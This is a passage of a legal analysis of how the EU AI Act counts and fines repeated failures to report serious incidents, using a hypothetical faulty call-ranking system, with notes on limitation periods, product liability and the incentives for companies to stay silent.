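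Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently infringed its obligations. Negligence is easier to prove if the provider already knew the cause of the malfunction. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but gives the Commission no express power to impose them.

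### Ten missing reports

Suppose the provider reports A but not ten later injuries, one every six months from February 2028 to August 2032. On the separate-incident reading, it has missed ten deadlines and breached Article 73 ten times. But if the authority relies on Article 17, the breach may be a single defective reporting procedure that lasted more than four years. On the single-incident reading, the provider may not have breached Article 73 at all, because the article does not clearly require updates.

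Under EU competition law, a series of acts can form a single infringement if they belong to an overall plan with the same aim, as the Court of Justice accepted in *Commission v Anic Partecipazioni* (1999). A company manual that tells staff not to report recurrences looks rather like an overall plan, but ten oversights by ten employees do not. The comparison is imperfect because the case concerned a cartel, whose members act together on purpose.

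National law may favour separate fines. Austria generally imposes a separate administrative penalty for each offence, and Germany sets a separate fine for each distinct act. The Court of Justice limited the Austrian approach in *Maksimovic* (2019), a case about missing paperwork for workers posted from abroad. Austria had imposed a separate fine for each worker, with a minimum amount per fine and no overall ceiling. The Court found the combined effect of these and other rules disproportionate.

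*Maksimovic* would not rule out ten fines under the AI Act, which sets maximum amounts but no minimum. It does suggest that a court would examine the total as well as each fine. If the maximum is €3 million per infringement, ten infringements could in theory lead to €30 million in fines. An authority that found only one infringement could still consider its duration, the number of people affected and the harm they suffered, but could not impose a fine above €3 million.

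Counting the omissions as one infringement does not always help the provider, because the AI Office's five-year limit for a continuing or repeated infringement starts only when the infringement ends. If the Office acted in March 2034, the provider could argue that it was too late to punish the first three of the ten omissions, from February 2028 to February 2029. That defence would fail if all ten were one continuing or repeated infringement. Even a single missing report may be a continuing infringement, since the provider could end it at any time by sending the report.

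The count also matters if several countries are involved. If Austria had already fined the provider for not reporting B, Article 99(7) would require Germany to consider that fine when punishing "the same infringement". The provider could also invoke the rule against being punished twice for the same offence. Both arguments are weaker if the failures to report B and C are separate infringements.

### Reports as evidence, and the temptation to leave them out

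A provider may worry more about giving injured patients evidence than about a fine. The report on A shows what the provider knew before B called, and a report on B shows that the provider knew before C died that the danger had continued. C's family could use these dates in a negligence claim to argue that a reasonable company would have switched off the ranker by March. A prosecutor investigating the death could do the same.

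A manufacturer's knowledge of a defect matters less under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, because the manufacturer can be liable without being at fault. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, including while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. The report on A would make that defence very difficult for the company behind the ranker, because the company had already discovered the fault.

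If the provider didn't report B, its engineers' tickets, emails and test results would still show when they found the cause, and a court can order a company to disclose relevant documents. C's family could then also point to the missing report. Silence helps the provider mainly because the family may not know that software ranked the call, or that the same fault had injured anyone else, and so nobody may ever ask for the documents.

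A company can therefore have a financial incentive to stay silent. Suppose reporting B would cost the company €1 million in lost contracts, and an authority would impose the maximum fine of €3 million if it discovered the omission. If those were the only costs, silence would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below one in three. The call centre's own duty to inform the authority raises that chance, but only if its staff connect the long wait with the ranking.

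Article 99(7) reduces this incentive. Authorities must consider, as appropriate, whether the provider disclosed the infringement itself, how far it cooperated, whether it acted intentionally, and what losses it avoided. An authority could therefore take the €1 million in saved contracts into account. The company would struggle to present its silence as an innocent mistake if it had already filed a report on the same fault. But these factors affect the fine only after someone has discovered the omission, and they cannot raise it above the maximum.

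The legislature could also restrict how authorities use the reports. In Germany, an authority may use a company's notice of a personal data breach to fine that company only if the company consents. Article 73 has no such protection. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office use information collected under its Article 75a investigative powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation", but that still allows fines under the Act, and providers submit incident reports under a different article. A rule like Germany's would make it safer to report B's injury. It would not stop B from suing, and it should not protect a provider that reported the injury but left the ranker unchanged.
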